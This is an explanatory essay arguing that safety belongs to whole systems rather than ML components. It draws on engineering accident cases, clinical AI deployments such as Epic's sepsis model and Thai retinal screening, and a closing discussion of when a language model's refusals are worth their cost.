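# Safety as a property of the system, not of the machine-learning component: context, interface specifications and how to link them

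## Why safety is judged on systems and not on components

System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how whole systems cause accidents and how to design and run them so that they rarely do. A system here includes hardware, software, the people who operate them and the procedures those people follow. The field developed in the twentieth century, as machines became too complex for engineers to judge their safety one part at a time. Its central claim is that safety is a property of the whole system, and that nobody can establish it by inspecting the parts separately.

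Many systems now contain machine-learning (ML) components, which are parts whose behaviour a computer has learned from data, such as an object detector in a car, a risk score in a hospital or a language model. Laboratory tests alone can't show whether such a component is safe, because it can do well in all of them and still contribute to a death once installed, or make errors every day that hurt nobody.

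### The basic terms

The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a small robot that delivers parcels along the pavement. If its ML component is a pedestrian detector, the detector's interface with the rest of the robot consists of the camera images it receives and the list it returns of places where it has found people. A specification states what the component must deliver at that interface, for instance "report every person within ten metres, within a tenth of a second". *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata* (Chen and Motet, 2009) uses "reliability" to mean the probability that a component satisfies its specified requirements. A detector that meets the ten-metre rule on 99 images out of 100 has a reliability of 99 per cent on images of that kind.

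Harm is damage in the world, such as a pedestrian's broken leg. The textbook chapter also counts lost money, pollution and stress as harm. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In the chapter's example, the robot goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians, which is a hazard even if the pavement is empty and no one is hurt.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer whose work underlies much of the modern field, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to an accident when it coincides with a set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this definition limits hazards to things designers can control, so that each hazard can be converted into a design constraint. For example, a robot moving too fast to stop when it cannot see well is a hazard, because a child might run out from behind a parked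 van. Designers cannot prevent that, so they limit the robot's speed in poor light.

An emergent property is a property of the whole that depends on how the parts interact. For example, stopping distance is a property of the moving robot that depends on the braking force, the detector's delay and the pavement's grip. Predicting whether the robot will stop before it reaches the child requires considering all of these together.

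A safe system can still have accidents. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) reports that regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia treat a system as safe once the remaining risks are tolerable, meaning that reducing them further would cost grossly more than it would gain.

### Safe systems from unreliable parts

Leveson's best-known lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She shows why it isn't necessary with the example of a tank that stores flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable, since it bursts less often. But when it does burst, it bursts at a higher pressure, and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs does more for safety, and it lets engineers use thinner, less reliable walls.

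The same approach is possible with the delivery robot. Its builders could spend a year raising the detector's accuracy, or they could cap the robot at a slow walking pace and fit a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. With both measures in place, the robot could fail to detect many people without breaking anyone's leg.

A system's safety still depends on some of its components being reliable. The valve has to open, the bumper has to cut the motor, and even the thin wall has to withstand the pressure at which the valve opens. Safety engineering shifts the need for reliability to parts that can meet it, usually simpler ones.

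In formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, "safety" has a different meaning. Following the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, a safety property is any statement of the form "something bad never happens". Gleirscher and Kugele use this definition to put safety and reliability on one scale. A reliability requirement is that the mean number of steps before the first bad thing must exceed some number *n*. If we replace the mean with the minimum and let *n* go to infinity, we get a safety property in Lamport's sense, so safety is very strict reliability. This comparison works only if "bad thing" means the same in both cases, but in practice reliability engineers mean a departure from the specification, while safety engineers mean harm, such as a broken leg.

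### The Mars Polar Lander

The other half of Leveson's lesson is that a system can fail even when its parts meet their specifications. Writers on safety often illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that began its descent to Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, and JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as a premature shutdown of the descent engines.

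The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal. In tests the signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds was therefore never taken as a touchdown, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always was. For signals in between, it depended on when the signal began relative to the readings.

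The software stored the result and never cleared it. At 40 metres above the surface, the radar enabled the shutdown logic. A routine checked for faulty sensors at that moment and found none, because the jolt had long passed. Since the touchdown result was still stored, the engines stopped, and the lander fell to the ground, hitting it at roughly 20 metres per second.

The craft sent no data during descent, so this account is a reconstruction. The board could not exclude other causes but had little doubt about this one, because engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister craft in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one sensor gave a signal that lasted long enough to stop the engines.

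Chen and Motet write as if every part of the Mars Polar Lander met its specification: the designers expected the legs to produce noise, and the software treated the signals as its requirements directed. According to JPL's board, however, the system-level requirements prohibited any use of the sensor data until the craft was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40. The project team did not carry this prohibition over into the software specification. The code therefore met the software specification but violated the system-level requirements. The board refers to software errors, but whether a component failed depends on which document counts as its specification.

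The case does establish that no part broke and that tests written from the software specification could not have exposed the fault. Another team had the knowledge that would have exposed it. Engineers saw the false signals in a leg test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later the software team walked through the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 the project team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error had disconnected the sensors. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The fault emerged on the sister craft, after a test engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, released it and saw the engines shut down.

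### Safety as an emergent property

The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson's explanation of such cases: "safety is an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context". She separates component failure accidents, in which something breaks, from system accidents, which result from interactions among parts. Reliability engineering concentrates on component failures. She argues that preventing system accidents requires treating safety as a control problem, in which engineers state constraints on the system's behaviour and then make sure that something enforces each one.

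A small accident at an English chemical plant illustrates such a constraint. A computer controlled two valves, one for the catalyst entering a reactor and one for the water that cooled it. The plant's engineers had programmed it to respond to any abnormal signal by sounding an alarm and leaving every valve as it was. One day, a signal indicating low oil in a gearbox arrived just after the catalyst had gone in, as the computer was starting to increase the water flow. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

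Chen and Motet model this as a machine that steps through a sequence of actions. In normal operation, catalyst and water alternate. The hazardous sequence ends with catalyst, oil signal, alarm, stop. Chen and Motet then write down the missing constraint, that opening the catalyst valve must always lead to opening the water valve. Combining this constraint mathematically with the model of the controller removes every sequence that violates it. The constraint concerns the order of two actions, so inspecting the catalyst valve, the water valve and the oil gauge separately would not reveal it. As they acknowledge, the method works only if somebody has thought of the constraint first.

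Their list of system accidents also includes one that fits the category only loosely, the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its inertial reference unit, carried over from Ariane 4, was exposed to larger accelerations than Ariane 4 had produced. A calculation in the unit overflowed, and the unit stopped working. This was a component failure, even if the reason was a mismatch between the component and its new surroundings.

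Engineers must analyse a whole system before they can know which demands to place on its parts. Once they have done that and divided the system into parts, they can restate its safety as a set of those demands, as Gleirscher and Kugele agree. A sceptic could therefore call every system accident a specification failure, since checking the reactor controller against the right specification would have been enough. Gleirscher and Kugele touch on this with a warehouse robot that kills someone because it has no function for stopping early in front of moving obstacles. Nothing in the robot fails, unless the missing function counts as a fault. I do not think the choice of label matters much.

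### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, gave this reasoning a compact form in the 1990s:

W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a statement about the world that people want to be true. S is the specification of the machine. W is the set of assumptions about the world in which the machine will run. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so if everything on the left is true, R must be true as well. The machine interacts with the world only through its sensors and actuators, so S alone entails very little about the world, and W has to supply the rest.

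The standard illustration is the landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The aircraft overran the runway and two of the 70 people aboard died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*. The tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew followed the flight manual and came in faster than usual. According to the investigators' account, reproduced in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft touched down so lightly that the left landing-gear leg did not compress enough for the computer to register a landing. The thrust reversers and the spoilers, panels on the wings that help to press the aircraft onto its wheels, deployed about nine seconds late.

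The computer withheld these devices for a good reason. In flight they can bring an aircraft down, so the designers wanted them available on the ground and nowhere else. In simplified form, write *g* for "the aircraft is on the ground", *c* for "both legs are compressed" and *b* for "the braking devices are available". Then:

- R: *b* if and only if *g*
- S: *b* if and only if *c*
- W: *c* if and only if *g*

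S and W together imply R. But for nine seconds at Warsaw, *g* was true and *c* was false. W was therefore false, and R failed even though the software did what S prescribed. For the spoilers, the real logic also accepted spinning wheels as a sign of landing. This adds a second assumption of the same kind, that the wheels spin once the aircraft has landed, which can be false on a wet runway because tyres can ride up on a film of water and hardly turn.

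The Mars lander failed differently from the earlier case, where W was false. Its mechanical engineers had a true W, which included the fact that unfolding the legs sets off the sensors. Given that fact, the software specification did not entail the requirement that the engines run until touchdown. More reliable software would have saved neither craft, because reliability is the probability that S holds, and it doesn't measure whether W is true or whether W and S entail R. Testers can compare a machine with S in a laboratory, but to check W someone has to examine the actual runways, weather and legs it describes.

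### What changes when the component is learned

The A320's designers could at least write S down, but a learned component usually has nothing comparable. Nobody has a rule over pixel values that identifies pedestrians, including a man in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a hedge, but excludes a woman on a poster. If such a rule existed, a programmer could implement it without training a model. Instead, engineers collect images, people label them, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The data therefore determine what the component does. The textbook chapter concludes that for many models we cannot even say what "correct" means.

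There are precise properties that one can state for a learned model. Robustness is the usual candidate:

for all *x* and *x′*: if *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*)

Here *f* is the model, *d* measures how far apart two inputs are, and ε is a small number. The formula requires the model to give the same answer for inputs that are close together, but the answer need not be right, so a detector that never reports anybody satisfies it. No model that gives more than one answer can satisfy it everywhere, because some inputs always lie next to the boundary where the answer changes.

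Some errors are therefore certain, and the chapter advises treating every learned model as an unreliable component and planning for its mistakes. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the specification S can at best be "reports most pedestrians, under conditions like those in the data", rather than "reports every pedestrian". The designers must find assumptions W about the world and a surrounding system for which this weaker S is still enough to meet the requirement R.

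W must now also include the assumption that the data represented the right thing. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a well-known case from American health care. A model helped to allocate extra care to high-risk patients, and its developers used each patient's past medical costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients with equivalent conditions had much lower costs because of structural inequality, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried explicitly about bias, but they falsely assumed that cost tracks illness equally well in everyone. That assumption was about the world, and testing how accurately the model predicted cost would not have revealed the error.

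The system in which a model is used can also affect the data used to train and test models. Dobbe describes models that predict where crime will occur. Police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and the records of those arrests are then used to train or test the next model. Even if engineers have adjusted the model's outputs to satisfy some measure of fairness, the patrols reintroduce the discrimination.

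Kroll and colleagues think that the novelty of these problems is overstated, and that believing in it has led developers to abandon requirements engineering, the ordinary discipline of writing down what software is for. They have a point, but the missing definition of "pedestrian" is still just as hard to write. Engineers can, however, specify how far away the robot must detect a person and how soon it must report one.

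### Benchmark scores and *Unsafe at any AUC*

The title of Kroll and colleagues' July 2026 paper adapts that of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 attack on the American car industry. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for models that sort cases into two classes. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A pedestrian classifier with an AUC of 0.95 has a 95 per cent chance of ranking a random image with a person above a random image without one. The score is the same whether the classifier is used in a photo album or in a lorry.

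Kroll and colleagues' main criticism is that the distinction between component and system is "routinely collapsed" in AI. Scores for fairness, bias, alignment or robustness are properties of a component, as are scores on benchmarks with "safety" in their names. Kroll and colleagues consider such scores necessary for responsible design but not sufficient to establish safety. They apply this to large general-purpose models too. In their view, treating such a model as one component hides the interactions among the many components, inputs and human decisions it contains.

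They support the charge with historical disasters, including Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger*, and with examples from current AI practice. They did not survey developers or count safety claims, so "routinely" is their judgement. The logical part of the charge doesn't depend on such a survey. A benchmark score is at best evidence that some S holds, and the Warsaw case is enough to show how little that can establish about safety. Whether it follows that one can ask no safety question at all about a model alone is disputed.

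The paper's argument is less certain for filters and guard models, the extra components that developers place around a model to block dangerous outputs. Kroll and colleagues list reliance on them as a symptom of the confusion. The textbook chapter lists guardrails among the classic ways to build a safe system from unreliable parts, along with human oversight and reversible actions. I think both can be right. A pressure valve makes a tank safer because an engineer worked out how the tank explodes and at what pressure the valve must open. If a developer adds a filter without any such analysis and tests it on its own benchmark, the score measures the filter and not the safety of the system.

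## Describing the context that makes a component safe or unsafe

Before choosing tests for an ML component, someone has to describe its context, which is everything outside the component that affects whether its output leads to harm. A complete description is impossible, but in most cases six factors determine whether the component is safe.

### Six factors

A learned component's error rate is an average over different kinds of input, so it changes when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the delivery robot's detector misses 1 per cent of people on foot and 20 per cent of people in wheelchairs. On a campus where one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, it misses about 1.2 per cent of everyone it meets. Outside a rehabilitation clinic where three in ten do, the same detector misses 6.7 per cent. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes such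 gaps between groups as a normal result of training, which lowers the overall error rate by reducing errors on common cases while increasing them on rare ones. Its example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used on military veterans or people in rural areas.

Safety also depends on how often a situation arises in which an error can hurt somebody. If the detector misses one in a hundred people who step into the robot's path, and someone does so once a week on a quiet campus, the robot misses a person about every two years. On a shopping street where 200 people a day step in front of it, it misses about two people a day.

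A component's output affects safety only through what a person or another part of the system does with it. One robot might brake whenever the detector reports a person, so it would also stop for shadows, but that is only a nuisance. Another might wait for three reports in a row, which removes most false alarms but delays braking for a real child. The same detector can therefore be good enough for one tracking program and not for another, and the same estimate of a vehicle's position can be safe under one controller and unsafe under another. People who read a component's output differ just as much in how they use it.

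Many errors are harmless because something corrects them in time. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector misses a person in one picture but not in the next, detection is delayed by a tenth of a second. A robot at walking pace covers 15 centimetres in that time, and a car on a motorway covers three metres. Systems can also act to allow more time for correction. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down as it approaches, because the object may become recognisable at a shorter distance.

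The severity of the outcome depends mostly on what the system can do to people, and hardly at all on the component. A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about 34 joules of energy. A 1,500-kilogram car at 15 metres per second carries 5,000 times as much, so the same failure to detect a pedestrian causes a bruise if the system is the robot and probably a death if it is the car.

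Finally, the context includes the system's other protections, such as the robot's bumper. If the detector misses one person in 100 and the bumper fails in one collision in 1,000, both fail once in 100,000 encounters, provided the two failures are independent. Failures often aren't independent, though. For example, a second camera running the same model adds little protection in fog, because the fog that hides a child from one camera also hides her from the other.

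### One classifier in two clinics

An invented example shows how much these factors can change while the component stays the same. A screening classifier raises an alarm for 90 per cent of ill patients (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 95 per cent of healthy ones (its specificity). Two clinics each screen 20,000 people with it. One is a specialist clinic where 10 per cent of the patients are ill, and the other screens the general public, where 0.5 per cent are ill.

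The specialist clinic has 2,000 ill patients and 18,000 healthy ones. The classifier raises an alarm for 1,800 of the ill patients and 900 (5 per cent) of the healthy ones, so 1,800 of its 2,700 alarms, or 67 per cent, are correct.

The public clinic has 100 ill patients and 19,900 healthy ones. The classifier detects 90 of the ill patients, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones, which is 995 people. Only 90 of its 1,085 alarms are correct, or about 8 per cent.

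Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. With *p* for the proportion of patients who are ill, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The two clinics have nearly the same number of false alarms, but one has far fewer ill people to find. Testing the classifier on its own would not reveal this, because *p* is a property of the clinic. The example also optimistically assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. In practice, they usually change too, because a different population brings a different mix of inputs.

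Only 8 per cent of the public clinic's alarms are true, and whether that is a safety problem depends on who acts on them. If a doctor spends ten minutes checking each alarm, the specialist clinic needs 450 hours of her time, or 15 minutes for each ill patient found. The public clinic needs 181 hours, or two hours for each ill patient found. Healthy people who trigger an alarm lose an afternoon and perhaps some sleep. The main hazard is that the doctor, after eleven false alarms for every true one, stops checking closely and misses an ill patient.

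Now suppose that the alarm itself orders a treatment, and that the drug seriously injures one in 50 of the people who take it. The hazard is then that the system orders treatment for a patient who does not have the disease. In the specialist clinic, the drug injures 54 people, or one for every 33 ill patients treated. In the public clinic, it injures about 22 people, of whom 20 were healthy, or one for every four ill patients treated. The public clinic has fewer injuries in total, but few doctors would accept one injury for every four ill patients treated.

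Having a doctor sign each drug order after an alarm prevents most of these injuries only if she checks the order first. If she signs every order without looking, the patients are no better off than under the automatic system. A context description should therefore record what the person does with the output, how long she has and what other information she can see, not just that there is a "human in the loop".

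### Ariane 5 and a faster trajectory

Engineers who reuse software put an old component into a new context, often reassured that it has worked for years. The inertial reference unit that failed on Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, ran practically the same software as the one on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a function that Ariane 5 did not need.

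The function aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently, but the project kept the function so that the two rockets would share software. During those 40 seconds it calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

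Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such conversions. To keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, they protected four and left three unprotected, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. This was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. One of the unprotected values overflowed about 37 seconds after the start of the launch sequence, and the processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

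The rocket carried a backup unit for this emergency, but it had identical hardware and software and had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer interpreted diagnostic data from the failed primary unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket broke up within about two seconds.

The mix of inputs changed. The assumption that horizontal velocity stays low in the first 40 seconds held for one rocket but not the other. The backup could not help because the designers had meant it for random hardware faults, and a design error affects both copies at once.

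The project knew the new trajectory because it had designed it. But the partners agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification, and the tests of the unit then left it out too. Engineers simulated the complete flight using software models in place of the real units, and the Board concluded that including the real units could have exposed the fault. It also criticised the specification for not stating the limits on the unit's use, and argued that such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. With such a statement, an engineer could have compared the limits with the planned flight on paper.

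### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. No authority officially investigated the accidents. Leveson's account in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, is based on lawsuits, government records and correspondence.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a beam current about 100 times as great, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, so the basic hazard was that the strong beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, replaced many of them with software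 checks in the Therac-25 and reused some of the older machines' software.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron. She corrected the entry, the screen showed the settings as verified, and she started the beam. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain. It also displayed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the sensors that measured the beam had saturated. She pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations estimated that the patient, who died five months later, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

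The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25 but injured no one. Accidents rarely allow a more controlled comparison, although the two machines also differed in other ways. The key difference was the Therac-20's other protections, including hardware interlocks. These interlocks also concealed the error, so the software's clean record was partly due to the hardware. Leveson notes that the Therac-25 software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that the manufacturer mistook this reliability for safety.

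The operator was the remaining protection, but her situation made her a weak one. The overdose was over before she could react, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Malfunction messages were common, and a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 on some days. The operator's instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason.

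Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because it has already had extensive use. Past use is evidence about the old context, and it applies to a new context only as far as the two are similar. Repairs to the Therac-25 included a circuit that cut the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength. Leveson and Turner note that this protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, including undiscovered ones. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups designers still use, so such protections may have become less independent.

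### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Context can also cause trouble when a component does what its designers intended. Google built a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, in photographs of the retina. In Thailand, which had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be checked, and results could take ten weeks. The model took less than ten minutes and identified signs of the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

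Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the model. Its developers had set it to reject photographs below a certain quality, a sensible precaution against unreliable results. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

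A rejected image is harmless in itself, but the clinics' rules then required the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Some nurses thought these trips were unnecessary because they could see no disease in the images. The mix of inputs had changed, and a referral rule based on the output turned that change into a burden on patients.

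*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed the study's protocol rather than the model, so that eye specialists looked at the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone ordered a referral. Observation and interviews are well suited to uncovering such problems, but they can't show how many patients missed treatment or lost their sight because of these problems.

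The model remained accurate in a larger trial within Thailand's national screening programme. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and reports an accuracy of 94.7 per cent for disease that threatened vision. Regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The trial is therefore good evidence about the model, and about patients' safety in a system that includes those specialists. A clinic that used the model to replace them would be a different system, and the trial does not show whether its patients would be safe.

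### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

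*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Epic's own documentation gives 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Patient Safety Solutions' summary of the results reports that the model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients and still missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Its specificity was 83 per cent and its positive predictive value was 12 per cent. The formula above gives the same positive predictive value when 6.6 per cent of hospitalisations involve sepsis.

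Part of the gap arose because Epic and the study defined sepsis differently. One of the study's authors says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations of the same version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

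Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own data. To compare them, the researchers set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases for which it could give a usable score.

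| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the sites still differed widely. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts was right than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital worried mainly about false alarms would therefore rank these two sites wrongly if it looked only at AUC. Copying settings between sites would be worse, because the threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases at Emory, in Atlanta, would have caught fewer in Michigan, where the researchers had to lower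 it to 14.

Wong and colleagues suggest several causes. The model probably detects infections that patients already have on arrival more easily than those that develop in hospital, and 72 per cent of Emory's sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 per cent of Michigan's. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large referral hospitals, which tend to have more complicated cases. The study can't separate these causes because it has only four sites, which differ in many ways. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, also attributes uneven results to differences between hospitals in patients, practices and data quality.

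How quickly the laboratory returns blood counts also matters. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score without one. In Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and before a blood count was available, compared with 10 per cent at Emory. A hospital could therefore improve its sepsis warnings by speeding up its blood tests, without changing the model.

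The alerts may also have influenced the results, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts helped patients live longer.

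### A template

A context description can fit on one page. The one below covers the second version of the sepsis model at the University of Michigan, with figures from Wong and colleagues for November 2024 to March 2025. Their study examined the model's predictions but did not cover daily routines at the hospital, so the hospital would have to supply the entries marked "to add".

| What to record | Epic Sepsis Model, version 2, University of Michigan |
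|---|---|
| Component and settings | Model tuned on the hospital's own past patients; alert at a score of 14 (the study's threshold). To add: the threshold in daily use |
| Mix of inputs | Adults in the emergency department and wards of one large referral hospital; no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count |
| Frequency of the critical situation | Sepsis in 5.9% of encounters |
| What consumes the output | Clinicians, who find sepsis in about one of every eight patients flagged. To add: who receives the alert and what that person must do |
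| Time left to correct an error | Median of 7.3 hours between alert and sepsis; less than 2.7 hours in a quarter of the cases caught |
| Severity | 7.2% of the sepsis patients in the study died in hospital. To add: harm from unnecessary tests and antibiotics |
| Other protections | Clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. To add: nurse screening, and cover for patients without a score |

The last row has to be calculated. Of every 100 Michigan patients with sepsis, 30 had no usable score in time. The model caught 60 per cent of the other 70, which is 42. The hospital's other protections therefore have to find the remaining 58, even though staff may have come to expect an alert. The entries go out of date when the hospital's laboratory, patients or threshold change, so someone has to watch for these changes while the system is in use.

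## Which safety questions can be answered from the model alone

The sepsis template covers one model in one hospital. People use a general-purpose language model to write emails, plan voyages and repair software, and nobody can fill in such a template for every use. An assessor therefore needs to know which tests a developer can run once, on the model, and which somebody has to repeat on each system that contains it.

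### The argument from missing context

In March 2024 two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that developers and regulators expected too much from tests of the model. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, on the site AI as Normal Technology, is mainly about misuse. The argument has three steps:

1. Whether a model's output leads to harm depends on who receives it and what that person does with it.
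2. The model usually cannot see those facts, and someone with bad intentions can hide them.
3. The model therefore cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so nobody can delegate that decision to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email persuades someone to open a harmful link or file. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

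Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster and reads just like the other 999. The model will refuse the same share of honest and dishonest requests, so it will turn away 999 honest people for each fraudster, however strict its developer makes it. Further training can't improve this ratio, because the requests don't contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

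Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious links work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Developers can also look for misuse afterwards, which is easier because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account and sometimes the attack that followed.

The second step describes how people deploy models today, which could change. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes verifying users' credentials, such as their employer, to supply some of the missing context. Classifiers would sort the model's answers into risk categories, and the system would release an answer about advanced virology only to users with matching credentials. The proposal is conceptual, and it doesn't change the main conclusion, because the credential check is part of the system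 around the model.

### When a model should refuse anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions to their view that safety depends on context. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model can be built to refuse to generate it in any context. They say the same of copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent too, until a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the subject consented. They withdrew the example but still think that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off.

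The withdrawn example shows that a refusal can be right even when the model can't tell good requests from bad ones. Let *p* be the share of requests that are malicious, *H* the harm from answering one of those, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing every request of that kind is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

For child sexual abuse material, *C* is zero. For the persuasive emails, *H* would have to be more than 999 times *C* for refusal to be worthwhile. For questions about making a virus more infectious, *H* could be so large that refusal is worthwhile even if nearly everyone who asks is a student. It would therefore be a mistake either to rule out building protection into the model or to rely on it alone.

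However, *p*, *H* and *C* are facts about the context. *H* even depends on what the malicious user could have done without the model, a dependence Narayanan and Kapoor discuss as marginal risk. So a protection can be inside the model even though the evidence that justifies it comes from outside. Asking separately where to put a protection and where to look for evidence that it is needed resolves much of the dispute over whether safety is a "model property".

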